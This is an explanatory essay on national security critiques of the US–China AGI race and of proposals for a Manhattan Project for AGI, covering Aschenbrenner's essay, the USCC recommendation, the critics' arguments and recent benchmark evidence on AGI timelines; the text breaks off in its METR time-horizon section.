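# National Security Critiques of the AGI Race and of a Manhattan Project for AGI

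## What do the AGI race and Manhattan Project proposals claim?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Since 2024, some American writers, commissioners and officials have argued that the United States is in a race with China to build it, that the winner will dominate, and that the federal government should therefore fund or run the effort. Their usual model is the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime program that built the first atomic bombs. Most of the argument appears in two texts from 2024. One is a long essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The other is a recommendation to Congress from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created in 2000 to advise it on how trade with China affects national security.

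### The vocabulary

Both texts rely on ideas that the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every cognitive field. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals.

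In Bostrom's account, whether anyone gets such a lead depends on how long takeoff lasts compared with the gap between the leading project and the next one. Suppose the leader is six months ahead. If takeoff lasts three months, the leader has superintelligence before the runner-up has started takeoff, and may be able to stop the runner-up from finishing. If takeoff lasts ten years, the runner-up reaches every stage half a year late and neither side gets far beyond the other. Bostrom used "fast" only for a takeoff of minutes, hours or days. In the present debate it usually means months or a few years, and then a lot depends on whether the gap widens during takeoff. The usual reason to expect it to widen is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems, so the side with better AI also does faster research.

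### Aschenbrenner's argument

Aschenbrenner published the 165-page *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead* in June 2024. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI smarter than its makers, until the company fired him that April. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* reports that, by his account, he had asked outside experts for feedback on a safety document and OpenAI treated this as a leak. He launched an investment fund for AGI alongside the essay, so he stands to gain if investors come to share his forecast.

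He begins with two trends. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Situational Awareness* (2024), the abstract of a talk he gave that September, says computing power grows by about half an order of magnitude (a factor of about three) a year, and more efficient algorithms add roughly another half. Together they make a tenfold increase a year, or ten-thousandfold over four years. He adds gains from what he calls "unhobbling", such as turning a chatbot into an agent that can carry out tasks. He compares GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4, which came four years later, to a smart high-school student. He expects another jump of the same size by 2027, which would make AGI by then "strikingly plausible".

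The growth rates measure inputs. The claim that another ten-thousandfold increase would produce another jump of the same size is an extrapolation from past models, and a skeptic can question it while accepting every number.

*Summary of Situational Awareness*, a digest posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the essay's three reasons why growth may slow after this decade. Spending on AI cannot grow faster than the economy forever. Chip designers can switch from general-purpose to specialized processors, and from high-precision to low-precision arithmetic, only once. And by 2030, a large share of the world's best technical talent will probably have worked on AI already and made many of the easier advances. By the essay's own reasoning, then, if AGI does not arrive by around the end of the decade, the wait could be long.

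In Aschenbrenner's scenario, AGI leads to the automation of AI research. A lab that has one AGI can run copies of it on all its chips, and he imagines a hundred million of them making a decade's progress in a year. He puts the start of this "intelligence explosion" in 2028 or 2029 and superintelligence by 2030. This would turn a small lead into a large one, because a rival who starts six months late would be behind by about five years of progress at the earlier rate.

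In *The Project*, the fourth chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects that a lead of months could decide a war, and that the whole American arsenal will probably be obsolete by the early 2030s. He describes superhuman hacking, weapons from synthetic biology, and swarms of stealthy drones that could destroy a country's nuclear forces before it could use them. He thinks AGI is more like nuclear weapons, which also had civilian uses, than like the internet. Trent Kannegieter (2024), a critic of the essay writing for the national security site Lawfare, quotes its claim that "the free world's very survival" depends on the outcome.

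The argument for government control, unlike the argument for speed, rests mostly on the risk of theft. In a passage that Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) reproduced, Aschenbrenner wrote that American labs would leak their key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. A thief who copies a model's weights, the trained parameters that make it work, has the model. Aschenbrenner doubts that any private company could withstand the full effort of a state intelligence service, and he thinks security alone is enough to require a government project. This argument is in some tension with the rest of the essay, because if American labs are as insecure as he believes, the United States has no meaningful lead and the project would have to create one.

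*The Project* also gives reasons to do with command and safety. The head of a company with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, and constitutional checks on the armed forces have a longer record than the governance structures of AI labs. On safety, competing companies will tend to rush through the intelligence explosion, while a single national effort with a clear lead could use some of that lead to pause for a few months if its tests of a new model looked ambiguous. This is a more interesting claim than the usual one about beating China, because it treats the lead as valuable for the time it gives the project to be careful.

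He expects the project to resemble the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, though he allows that the government might nationalize the labs outright. It would perhaps be a joint venture between cloud companies, AI labs and the government, which the labs would join more or less voluntarily. Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He wants the Senate to confirm the key officials, since Congress did not know about the original Manhattan Project. Allies would join under an arrangement modeled on the Quebec Agreement, the wartime pact by which Britain and the United States pooled their nuclear work. Other countries, including non-democracies, would get a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects.

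Aschenbrenner insists that his main claim is a prediction. He thinks officials will step in once they see what is coming, probably by 2027 or 2028, whether or not anyone advises it. The open questions for him are how early and how competently they will do it. He admits that he is not confident in the government's competence, and notes that the first American committee on uranium gave the physicist Enrico Fermi $6,000 after months of delay. But he also calls the project the only sane option, so it seems fair that readers have mostly treated the essay as advocacy.

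### The Commission's recommendation

In November 2024, USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) recommended that lawmakers "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" an AGI capability. This was the first of the report's ten key recommendations, out of 32 in total. All twelve commissioners voted for the report.

The Commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", and added that they "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". (The Washington Times (2024) quoted the sentence a week later with "usurp" in place of "surpass".) The second standard is higher than the first. On most accounts, a system as good as people in every domain is AGI, but one that beats the best person alive at every task is close to superintelligence. Aschenbrenner distinguishes the two and relies on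 an intelligence explosion to get from AGI to superintelligence, whereas the Commission's wording combines them in a single goal.

The text then proposes two specific actions. One is for Congress to give the executive branch broad authority and funding to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. Federal agencies mostly spend money that Congress grants a year at a time, and a firm deciding whether to build a data center wants a customer who can commit for longer.

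Congress would also direct the secretary of defense to give items in the "artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating. This is the higher of two priority grades in the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which lets the government move its orders ahead of others. If a manufacturer cannot fill all its orders on time, it has to fill a DX order for, say, chips or electrical transformers before lower-rated and ordinary commercial orders. In a market short of chips and power equipment, the rating would be a strong tool, and other buyers would have to wait longer.

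The recommendation sets no budget and puts no agency in charge. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed it, told Axios (2025) that the Commission had left the design to the executive branch and that the work would have to be done through contracts with AI companies. He also described the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program as contracts with industry to reach a fixed goal. The Commission's proposal, like Aschenbrenner's, therefore does not closely resemble a secret laboratory in the desert.

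Kuiken thought it was critical for the United States to be the first mover. Asked about the danger that people could lose control of AGI, he acknowledged there were risks but said he would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese government. That is a reason to prefer American AGI to Chinese AGI, but it doesn't address the possibility that nobody controls it. Another commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change have often shifted the global balance of power.

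The Commission's 2024 report, as quoted in The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, described the United States and China as "neck and neck" in emerging technologies, with the leader varying by technology. Kuiken relied less on evidence of a Chinese AGI program than on caution. He had told his colleagues to assume that China could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to report that it had pulled ahead. Soon afterwards, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek surprised many Americans with the quality of its models. Randall Schriver, the Commission's vice chair, told Axios that the timing was "really quite helpful" because the new administration was looking at tighter export controls.

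The nine published key recommendations in USCC's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025) no longer include an AGI program, though a tenth, on competition in advanced technology, is classified. The report instead sets a national goal of "Quantum First" by 2030, with reasoning similar to the case for an AGI race. The Commission presumes that China is racing to build quantum computers that can break current encryption and is probably hiding its best work, and it warns that "first-mover advantage could yield irreversible strategic consequences". On AI, the report concentrates on chips, proposing that Chinese customers be allowed to rent the most advanced ones through the cloud, under license, but not to buy them.

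The USCC appears to have dropped its call for an AGI project after a year, at least in public. Chapter titles in its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on November 18, refer to China's use of data and its bid to control the AI "stack", from silicon wafers to model weights. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) summarizes the report's 30 recommendations and mentions no AGI program. It lists security assessments for Chinese AI models in sensitive American uses, a requirement that chip exporters show their sales to China do not crowd out American needs, and a national data initiative. Kuiken's emphasis seems to have changed too. In August 2026 he called a national data strategy the Commission's most important recommendation, according to 观察者网's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷：中国占尽优势，咱也得搞* (2026), a hostile Chinese retelling of a Reuters story.

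### Race language in official policy

The language of a race has lasted longer than the recommendation. In July 2025 the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which opens by describing the United States as in a race for global dominance in AI and compares it to the space race. But the plan defines winning differently, as having the largest AI ecosystem. It expects the country that does to set global standards and gain the economic and military benefits. The plan's three pillars are faster innovation, more infrastructure such as data centers and power, and diplomacy that spreads American AI among allies. Private companies do the building. Someone can support the plan without believing in takeoff or in a finish line.

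President Trump has since resisted calls to slow down. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that he had vowed never to "stifle" AI, while leading executives were urging caution. After the November midterm elections, the podcast host Rob Wiblin assessed what Congress might do in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. He described the president as strongly against both binding AI rules and "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the development of the most capable models. Refusing to slow private companies is compatible with the race argument, but it falls well short of a state-led project.

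On November 20, 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) released a joint report in which two House chairmen compared Chinese AI to telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to pay to remove it. The chairmen are concerned about open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that others can run and adapt them. They found that such models from China are already widely used across the American economy, and they want a competitively priced American alternative. They also attribute much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models, so part of Aschenbrenner's worry about theft now appears in an official document. The danger they describe is dependence on a rival's product, which a country could face even if it reached AGI first.

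Control of Congress is also changing after Democrats won both chambers in November, taking the House by at least 259 seats to 173, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Public opinion gives the new majority little reason to fund faster AI development. Wiblin cites polling in which 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. Tighter limits on chip exports to China have support in both parties.

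### The argument in five premises

With the rhetoric removed, the case for a national race to AGI comes down to five premises.

1. AGI is near. Aschenbrenner's date is 2027. The Commission gave none, but a crash program makes sense only if the goal is within reach.
2. Takeoff turns a small lead into a large one. AI that does AI research multiplies whatever advantage the leader starts with.
3. A large lead brings dominance. The leader can overcome any rival's defenses, including its nuclear forces, or at least dictate terms.
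4. China is racing. It is trying to get to AGI first, or will be soon, and it can steal what it cannot build.
5. A state-led project is the way to win. Private companies lack the security, the money or the legitimacy to do it alone.

Defenders don't need to be certain about any of these. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the first four has an independent 70% chance of being true. The chance that all four hold is then about 24%. A one-in-four chance that China could dictate terms to everyone else would justify very expensive precautions, and the true figure could be higher, since a fast takeoff may be more likely if AGI comes soon. Kuiken's advice to assume surprise follows this reasoning. It works as long as the precautions don't themselves raise the chance of disaster, for instance by provoking China or rushing the work on safety.

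A critic may reject one premise and accept the rest, and the policy that follows depends on which premise is rejected. Someone who thinks AGI is decades away can agree that it will bring dominance and still see no need for a crash program now. Someone who expects AGI in 2028 but doubts that leads will widen can accept being a few months behind. Someone can also expect a huge American lead in AI and think that China's nuclear missiles will deter the United States as well as they do today. If China is not racing, an American project might persuade it to start. And someone who accepts every premise about the race may still prefer to let private companies build AGI and to restrict China's access to chips, which is fairly close to what the Action Plan and the Commission's later reports propose.

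## Who are the critics, and what do they call Bay Area assumptions?

The critics of the race argument include former Pentagon officials, professors of international relations, China specialists and a former chief executive of Google. They agree that the United States should not stake its security on reaching AGI before China, but agree on little else. Some think AGI is a fantasy, while at least one expects something close to it by 2027.

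### What each critic rejects

Of these critics, Jon Lindsay, who teaches cybersecurity and international affairs at Georgia Tech, most flatly rejects the idea that AGI is near. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, Lindsay (2025) puts the chance of AGI appearing in 2027, 2030 or 2041 at "approximately zero". O'Shaughnessy (2023) made a milder case in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, written at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. He accepted that more data and computing power had produced better AI, but saw no guarantee that this would continue. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue that the date is too uncertain to organize policy around. Horowitz directs Perry World House, a global policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. He was a deputy assistant secretary of defense under President Biden and has been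 a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations. Kahn is an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

Other critics are willing to suppose that AGI arrives, but deny that it would let its owner dictate terms. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, thinks nuclear deterrence would survive AGI. His paper appears with those of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection that Perry World House and RAND commissioned. RAND is a research organization that does much of its work for the Pentagon. Karl Mueller adds in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe about AGI, so a false belief that a rival is about to gain the ability to launch a disarming strike could start a war. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank with many former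 defense officials on its staff, treats the matter as open. Its *Superpowers and AGI* offers a framework for how either Washington or Beijing might gain or lose power as AGI develops.

Other critics think the contest is about use. Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's top policy official for the first half of the Biden administration, and Jim Mitre of RAND count five AI races with China and think innovation alone will not win them. Kyle Chan, who studies China at the Brookings Institution, sees Chinese developers competing on efficiency, adoption and the integration of AI into physical machines. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes this to constraints on Chinese industry and to Beijing's priorities.

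Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, fears the race itself. He thinks rivalry is already making companies careless about safety and security, and he forecasts that AI will be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting policy and that the government needs time to deal with the dangers of advanced AI. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, joined Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, in warning that a Manhattan Project for AGI could backfire (Fortune, 2025).

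These critics don't make a single case. If Lindsay is right about timing, what Brundage fears won't happen, but Lindsay's advice is dangerously relaxed if Brundage is right. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, argues that the greatest danger is a long, uncertain period before AGI in which states misjudge each other, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Even if most national security experts are skeptical of the race, an official can't tell from that which part of the race argument to drop.

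### The beliefs in question

Many of these critics say that officials based strategy on beliefs they took from AI developers, or from people close to those developers, without testing those beliefs against what is known about war and state power. However, the critics list different beliefs.

Transformer's 2026 investigation, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, names three assumptions: AGI is imminent, it will arrive suddenly, and whoever gets there first will gain lasting dominance. In Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, the political scientist Henry Farrell lists four, which he calls the "New Washington Consensus": competition with China matters more than anything else, AGI is right around the corner, whoever reaches it first is likely to win, and America's big advantage is its control of the chips needed to train powerful AI. In a December 2025 essay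 quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2026), Schmidt says most leaders of AI development believe that ever-larger models will keep driving progress, that superintelligence may be two to five years away, and that the benefits will be unprecedented.

Only the short timeline is on all three lists. Schmidt's list doesn't mention China or dominance, and "San Francisco" is a loose label for those two assumptions. The idea of a decisive strategic advantage comes from Bostrom, who wrote about it while at Oxford. The idea of a technology race with China spread through American defense circles after 2017, when Beijing announced that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030. The belief that scaling up current methods will produce AGI within a few years does belong to the Bay Area.

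### Schmidt and Xu

The phrase "San Francisco consensus" is Eric Schmidt's, and he has used it both to explain the belief and to keep some distance from it. The Harvard Crimson's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Warns AI Could Think For Itself* (2025) dates the label to April 2025. *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) reports that in a talk that month he said he expected AGI within three to five years. By July, according to RAISE Summit's *AI and the Genesis of a New Epoch*, he was saying that the consensus expected AI to transform the world in about three years, while he expected it to take about six.

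In August 2025 Schmidt and Selina Xu, who researches China and AI in his office, published an essay in the New York Times titled "Silicon Valley Is Drifting Out of Touch With the Rest of America" (SFist, 2025). They wrote that nobody knows how soon AGI can be achieved, and that "science has yet to find a clear path to building intelligence that surpasses humans". They worried that companies fixated on AGI were alienating the public and neglecting uses for the AI that already exists. They said China was much more interested in those uses and might get ahead as a result.

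Farrell pointed out in his Programmable Mutter post that only months before the new essay, Schmidt had told Wall Street Journal readers to expect AI as good as the world's top scientists by the end of the decade. Farrell took the essay as a sign that Schmidt was giving up on the AGI bet. That reading now looks too strong, because at Harvard that December Schmidt predicted that AI would be able to learn on its own within four years. The same month, Schmidt (2025) wrote in *How the U.S. Can Lead* that AGI could shift the global balance of power, though he described several overlapping contests rather than one race. So his August complaint was mostly about priorities, since even a country that expects AGI by 2030 would be foolish to ignore everything AI can do before then.

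Schmidt's longer essay, *The San Francisco Consensus*, comes closer to the parochialism charge. He compares the belief to earlier consensuses, such as postwar Keynesian economics and the free-market "Washington consensus", which in his view mixed observable truth with ideology. He notes that wide agreement doesn't make a belief true, and that he and his colleagues were far too optimistic about what the internet would do to society. He adds that some leading researchers doubt that language models lead to AGI, that Europeans tend to be more skeptical, and that China is less absorbed by the question. But he says that if the consensus is right, the next few years will be decisive. He and Xu have since moved further from the industry's usual politics. In a second Times essay, described in Chief Organizer's *A Tech Turncoat on AI Boom* (2026), they spoke fairly well of Chinese restraint and wanted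 AI treated as a public project.

### How the beliefs reached Washington

By September 2023, according to O'Shaughnessy, talk of superintelligence had spread from "corners of Silicon Valley" to the British prime minister, the Oval Office, congressional hearings and the UN Security Council. Transformer gives the fullest account of how staff, funders and company lobbying spread it.

The staff came largely from a few places. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, which Schmidt chaired, warned that China's progress should concern all Americans and called for a fivefold increase in Pentagon AI spending. Jason Matheny worked there after researching existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. Matheny, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan were among several people who overlapped at CSET and the White House science office and did much of the work behind the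 2022 limits on chip exports to China. Chhabra and Buchanan later became White House technology advisers.

Much of the money came from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, a foundation backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and concerned with global catastrophic risks. It funded CSET, RAND and the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The foundation had once given OpenAI $30 million, and its founder later joined Anthropic.

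None of this shows what the officials would have believed otherwise. An administration that had never heard of Open Philanthropy might well have restricted chip exports to China, and Transformer itself says that senior officials' worry about AGI grew after ChatGPT, which came out a month after the first broad chip controls. Farrell quotes better evidence from interviews by Graham Webster, a China scholar at Stanford. Several former Biden officials told Webster that some key colleagues thought a self-improving system, or AGI, could arrive soon, and that they could not risk China getting there first. Farrell adds, as his own surmise, that this hope of self-improvement was the most important support for the whole policy.

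The lobbying is easier to document, but it concerns a somewhat different belief. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. In 2024 a website paid for by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would let China take the lead. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Trump administration's AI plan, including as a reason to relax copyright rules. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done.

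These arguments don't depend on a belief in AGI, and in the second Trump administration they have largely been made by people who reject it. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser who came from Andreessen Horowitz, called imminent AGI a harmful distraction that events had "effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, defined winning as a world that runs on American technology. The China race survived a change of government while the belief in imminent AGI lost much of its official support, so it seems wrong to treat the two as a single Bay Area assumption.

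The clearest case of a company promoting the complete argument dates from 2017, when, according to the New Yorker, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch.

The investigation isn't neutral either. It draws on a forthcoming paper by its author and others, one of whom, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, calls the race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction". It also discloses that Open Philanthropy is the publication's main funder. This conflict of interest should have made the author gentler on the foundation, but the article names the foundation as a source of the problem.

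### Prophecy and self-interest

Lindsay makes a harsher version of the charge, arguing that AGI talk has become eschatology, the part of religion concerned with the end of the world. In this story, a godlike machine arrives on a known date, saves the faithful and destroys everyone else. Lindsay casts Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposed worldwide ban on large training runs as the *katechon*, the theological term for whatever holds back the end. The investor Peter Thiel reverses the roles and casts regulation as the Antichrist. The essay is funny, but the comparison is weaker than it seems. A prediction can resemble a prophecy and still be correct, and people said similar things about the hydrogen bomb.

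Lindsay also argues that the stories contradict themselves. His example is a book on AI that Schmidt wrote with Henry Kissinger and others. It predicts both order and chaos, and both that leaders will be unable to trust their intelligence and that machines will kill with great precision. He says that since anything follows from a contradiction, such a story can support any policy. But most of these aren't contradictions. A general can have accurate missiles and bad information about the enemy, and predicting that a race will end either in loss of control or in one country's supremacy only expresses uncertainty about which will happen. A better complaint would be that a forecast that allows so many outcomes is hard to prove wrong.

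Lindsay's more substantial objection concerns judgment. Sensors can observe and weapons can act, but he thinks deciding what a war is for, and what is worth dying for, is as much a human task as it was in the Bronze Age. This is a reason to doubt that AI could run a war by itself, but a weaker reason to doubt AGI, unless AGI must have its own goals and values. He also uses a demanding definition of AGI, a single system that beats people in every area of cognition. He concedes that he can't do these questions justice in a short piece, so "approximately zero" is a surprisingly confident estimate.

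He is more persuasive on motives. AI firms, defense contractors and the military offices that buy from them all gain from fear of a Chinese victory, so their warnings should carry less weight. But a skeptic can find a selfish motive for almost any position. Lindsay says that AI firms support safety regulation because it hampers smaller competitors, whereas Transformer documents firms spending heavily to stop it. Both can be right, since different firms want different things. When AI executives began to play down AGI in August 2025, Goldman reported one explanation, that OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed people, and another from Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who thought Altman was avoiding the term to escape regulation. If self-interest explains both talking AGI up and talking it down, it is little help in predicting when AGI will arrive.

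### What a shared origin does and doesn't show

Where a belief came from affects how much weight to give to the number of people who hold it, but doesn't make it false. Physicists were the first to believe in the atomic bomb, and they were right, though many of them wanted government money.

Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance of AGI by 2030, then hears five analysts predict it. Each analyst would be twice as likely to make the prediction if it were true as if it were false. If all five reached it independently, her estimate should rise to about 78%. If one reached it and the other four repeated it, her estimate should rise to only about 18%. If that first analyst would have made the prediction whether or not it was true, because a contract or a fund depended on it, her estimate should stay at 10%.

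People at AI companies agree partly because they read the same essays, go to the same parties and own shares in one another's employers, and partly because they see models before the public does. Outsiders who haven't seen the same evidence should give that some weight. They can be parochial too if they haven't visited the Bay Area. Dan Wang, in his *2025 letter*, complains that some people on the East Coast insist driverless cars can't work while the cars fill the streets of the Bay Area. He has a point. In 2023 O'Shaughnessy used self-driving cars as his example of a huge investment in AI that had not paid off, but Fortune (2025) mentioned robotaxis in several American cities as a sign of change.

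The critics' interests should get the same scrutiny. If nuclear deterrence survives AGI, a scholar who has spent decades on deterrence keeps most of the value of that work. Former officials who tried to get the Pentagon to adopt AI now say that adoption is the real contest. Lindsay, who studies the ordinary problems of people and computers in military organizations, concludes that those problems deserve more attention. This side has corporate money too. Nvidia, which sells the chips, says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. These interests don't prove the critics wrong, and Aschenbrenner's fund doesn't prove him wrong either.

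The critics also aren't very independent of one another. Horowitz and Mitre edited the collection that includes work by Fearon, Mueller, Kreps and Brundage. Mitre wrote with Kahl, and Lindsay's essay came out alongside another report from Horowitz's institute. Much of the academic criticism has therefore come through that institute in Philadelphia and one program at RAND. But the contributors disagree a lot, which suggests they weren't copying one another. The editors let each of them choose a definition of AGI, and Kreps and Brundage reached opposite conclusions about speed.

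### Insiders and outsiders

Many people in this debate don't fit a split between Californian believers and Washington skeptics. Schmidt ran Google for a decade and also founded the Special Competitive Studies Project (Schmidt, *The AI-Enabled Future of U.S. National Security*, a statement to senators). The group hosts the annual Washington expo where Fortune found his view of AI and national defense becoming the consensus. CNAS hosted him as a speaker on military AI more than seven years before he named the San Francisco consensus (CNAS, 2017). Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, served on the advisory board of Schmidt's group, according to the Project for Media and National Security's *Cyber Media Forum* (2022), and CNAS lists Work among its resident experts. Farrell thinks there is an excellent case for calling Schmidt the most influential American foreign policy thinker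 of the early 21st century. If Farrell is right, Schmidt did more than almost anyone to bring the consensus to Washington, though he is also one of its best-known critics.

Ben Buchanan was a Georgetown professor who wrote about hacking and statecraft before he advised Biden on AI. In March 2025 he told Ezra Klein of the New York Times that he expected extraordinarily capable AI, the kind people call AGI, probably during Trump's second term. Sacks and Krishnan, who played down AGI while working in the White House, are technology investors. Brundage previously worked at OpenAI and is among the critics who expect AGI soonest.

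RAND is the hardest to place. Its Geopolitics of AGI Initiative, which co-commissioned the collection that includes Fearon's paper, discloses that it is partly funded by gifts made or recommended by donors including Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures (Moskovitz's own foundation), Longview, Founders Pledge and Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who has long funded work on AI risk. RAND says that donors have no influence over its findings. Transformer counts RAND among the institutions that taught the Biden administration to fear losing a race to AGI, and reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, credited a RAND draft for his plan to let a coalition of democracies get ahead of everyone else. Yet the initiative also published one of the best-known arguments that AGI would not overturn nuclear deterrence. The funding may well explain why so many people at RAND write about AGI, but it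 seems to be a poor predictor of their conclusions.

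## Is AGI as close as the proposals assume?

The case for a crash program depends heavily on AGI arriving soon, and Aschenbrenner's date was 2027. In 2024 and 2025, critics responded with specific claims about what language models could not do. Those claims can now be checked, and many look wrong. The critics' doubts about reliability and judgment have held up better, as has their complaint that forecasters don't agree on what AGI is.

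### The case against 2027

Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, replied to Aschenbrenner within two months. He first challenged the comparison of GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler. GPT-4 could do some things that few teenagers can, but it couldn't drive a car or do arithmetic with long numbers. If a model's abilities don't match a person's at any age, a line from preschooler to high-schooler doesn't show what the next model will be able to do. He then named four obstacles that he thought more computing power would not remove.

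- Models matched patterns and had not learned to reason. A model trained on "A is B" often couldn't work out that B is A. GPT-4 never got above 10% on arithmetic with five-digit numbers. On ARC, a set of abstract puzzles that avoid language, the best model scored 43% and people averaged 84%.
- Good public training data might run out around 2028, and copyright suits could remove some of it sooner. Much of what experts know has never been on the internet at all.
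- Models hallucinated, meaning that they made things up. An AI researcher that fabricates even a few results and then builds on them soon produces nothing useful.
- Aschenbrenner's "unhobbling" would not help enough. A model with web access still has to judge what to look for and what to believe.

Kannegieter claimed that solving these problems would take new ideas and more time, perhaps a decade, and that a decade would be long enough to make progress on safety and on trust between governments. He didn't call any of the problems unsolvable or argue that money or chips would run short.

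Horowitz and Kahn made the fuller policy argument in *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, published in Foreign Affairs in September 2025. OpenAI had released GPT-5 the month before, after its chief executive, Sam Altman, compared its research to the Manhattan Project. Horowitz and Kahn thought GPT-5 looked like a normal advance, and wrote that the best models still had the same weaknesses as those of 2022, including shallow reasoning, brittle generalization, hallucinations, no long-term memory and no ability to keep learning. They concluded that superintelligence was probably not imminent. They expected AI to develop as electricity did, through decades of work by many inventors and companies, none of which could shut out the others.

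Horowitz and Kahn conclude that the United States should prepare for a long competition. They argue that a government that rushes toward AGI will neglect duller work, such as training its own staff, repairing its data systems and buying AI that is useful now. It could end up with the best models and still fall behind countries that make better use of theirs. They still want officials to think about AGI, and they point out that public money for research, chips and electricity would help whether or not AGI is close.

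The article is weakest on the harm done by the focus on AGI. Horowitz and Kahn quote several politicians talking about AGI, but they don't identify an adoption program that lost money or people because of it, and they acknowledge that Trump's Action Plan avoids mentioning AGI explicitly. Most of the harm they describe would happen only if Congress funded a crash program. They also end by calling AGI a "myth", which is a much stronger claim than that it is probably not imminent.

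### What newer models have overtaken

Kannegieter relied on ARC because he thought it tested general reasoning outside the training data. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) that Anthropic's model of that name had scored 97.5% on the original puzzles. The foundation had already released a harder test, ARC-AGI-3, which puts a model in an unfamiliar environment where it must work out the rules. People can solve every environment. The best model scored 0.5% around the test's release in March 2026, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July. OpenAI's newest model had scored 62.7% by September, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

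GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% on the same day when run with software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's context. The 62.7% score is fairer for comparing companies. The foundation does not claim that Astra is AGI.

AI has improved just as fast at mathematics. Tier 4 of FrontierMath is a set of research-level problems from the research group Epoch AI. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that the best score rose from about 5% when Epoch launched the tier in July 2025 to 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra fourteen months later. In between, Epoch corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. Errors in the original problems can explain only part of such a large rise.

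Kannegieter's evidence that models couldn't reason was that they failed tests like these, and most of that evidence no longer holds. A skeptic can still say that models don't reason the way people do.

The data shortage hasn't stopped progress either. AI companies have relied on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) credits this method with the gains in coding and math, where a computer can check the answer. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic this fall. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR saw no evidence that data, algorithms or computing power would seriously hold the company back over the next twelve months. METR added that it had changed its mind about this several times and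 was not confident.

### How long a task can AI do?

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon. To calculate it, METR times skilled people on software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, has a model try the same tasks, and fits a curve of the model's success rate against the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts that the model will succeed half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty, so a model with a twelve-hour horizon may finish a twelve-hour task much faster than a person would.

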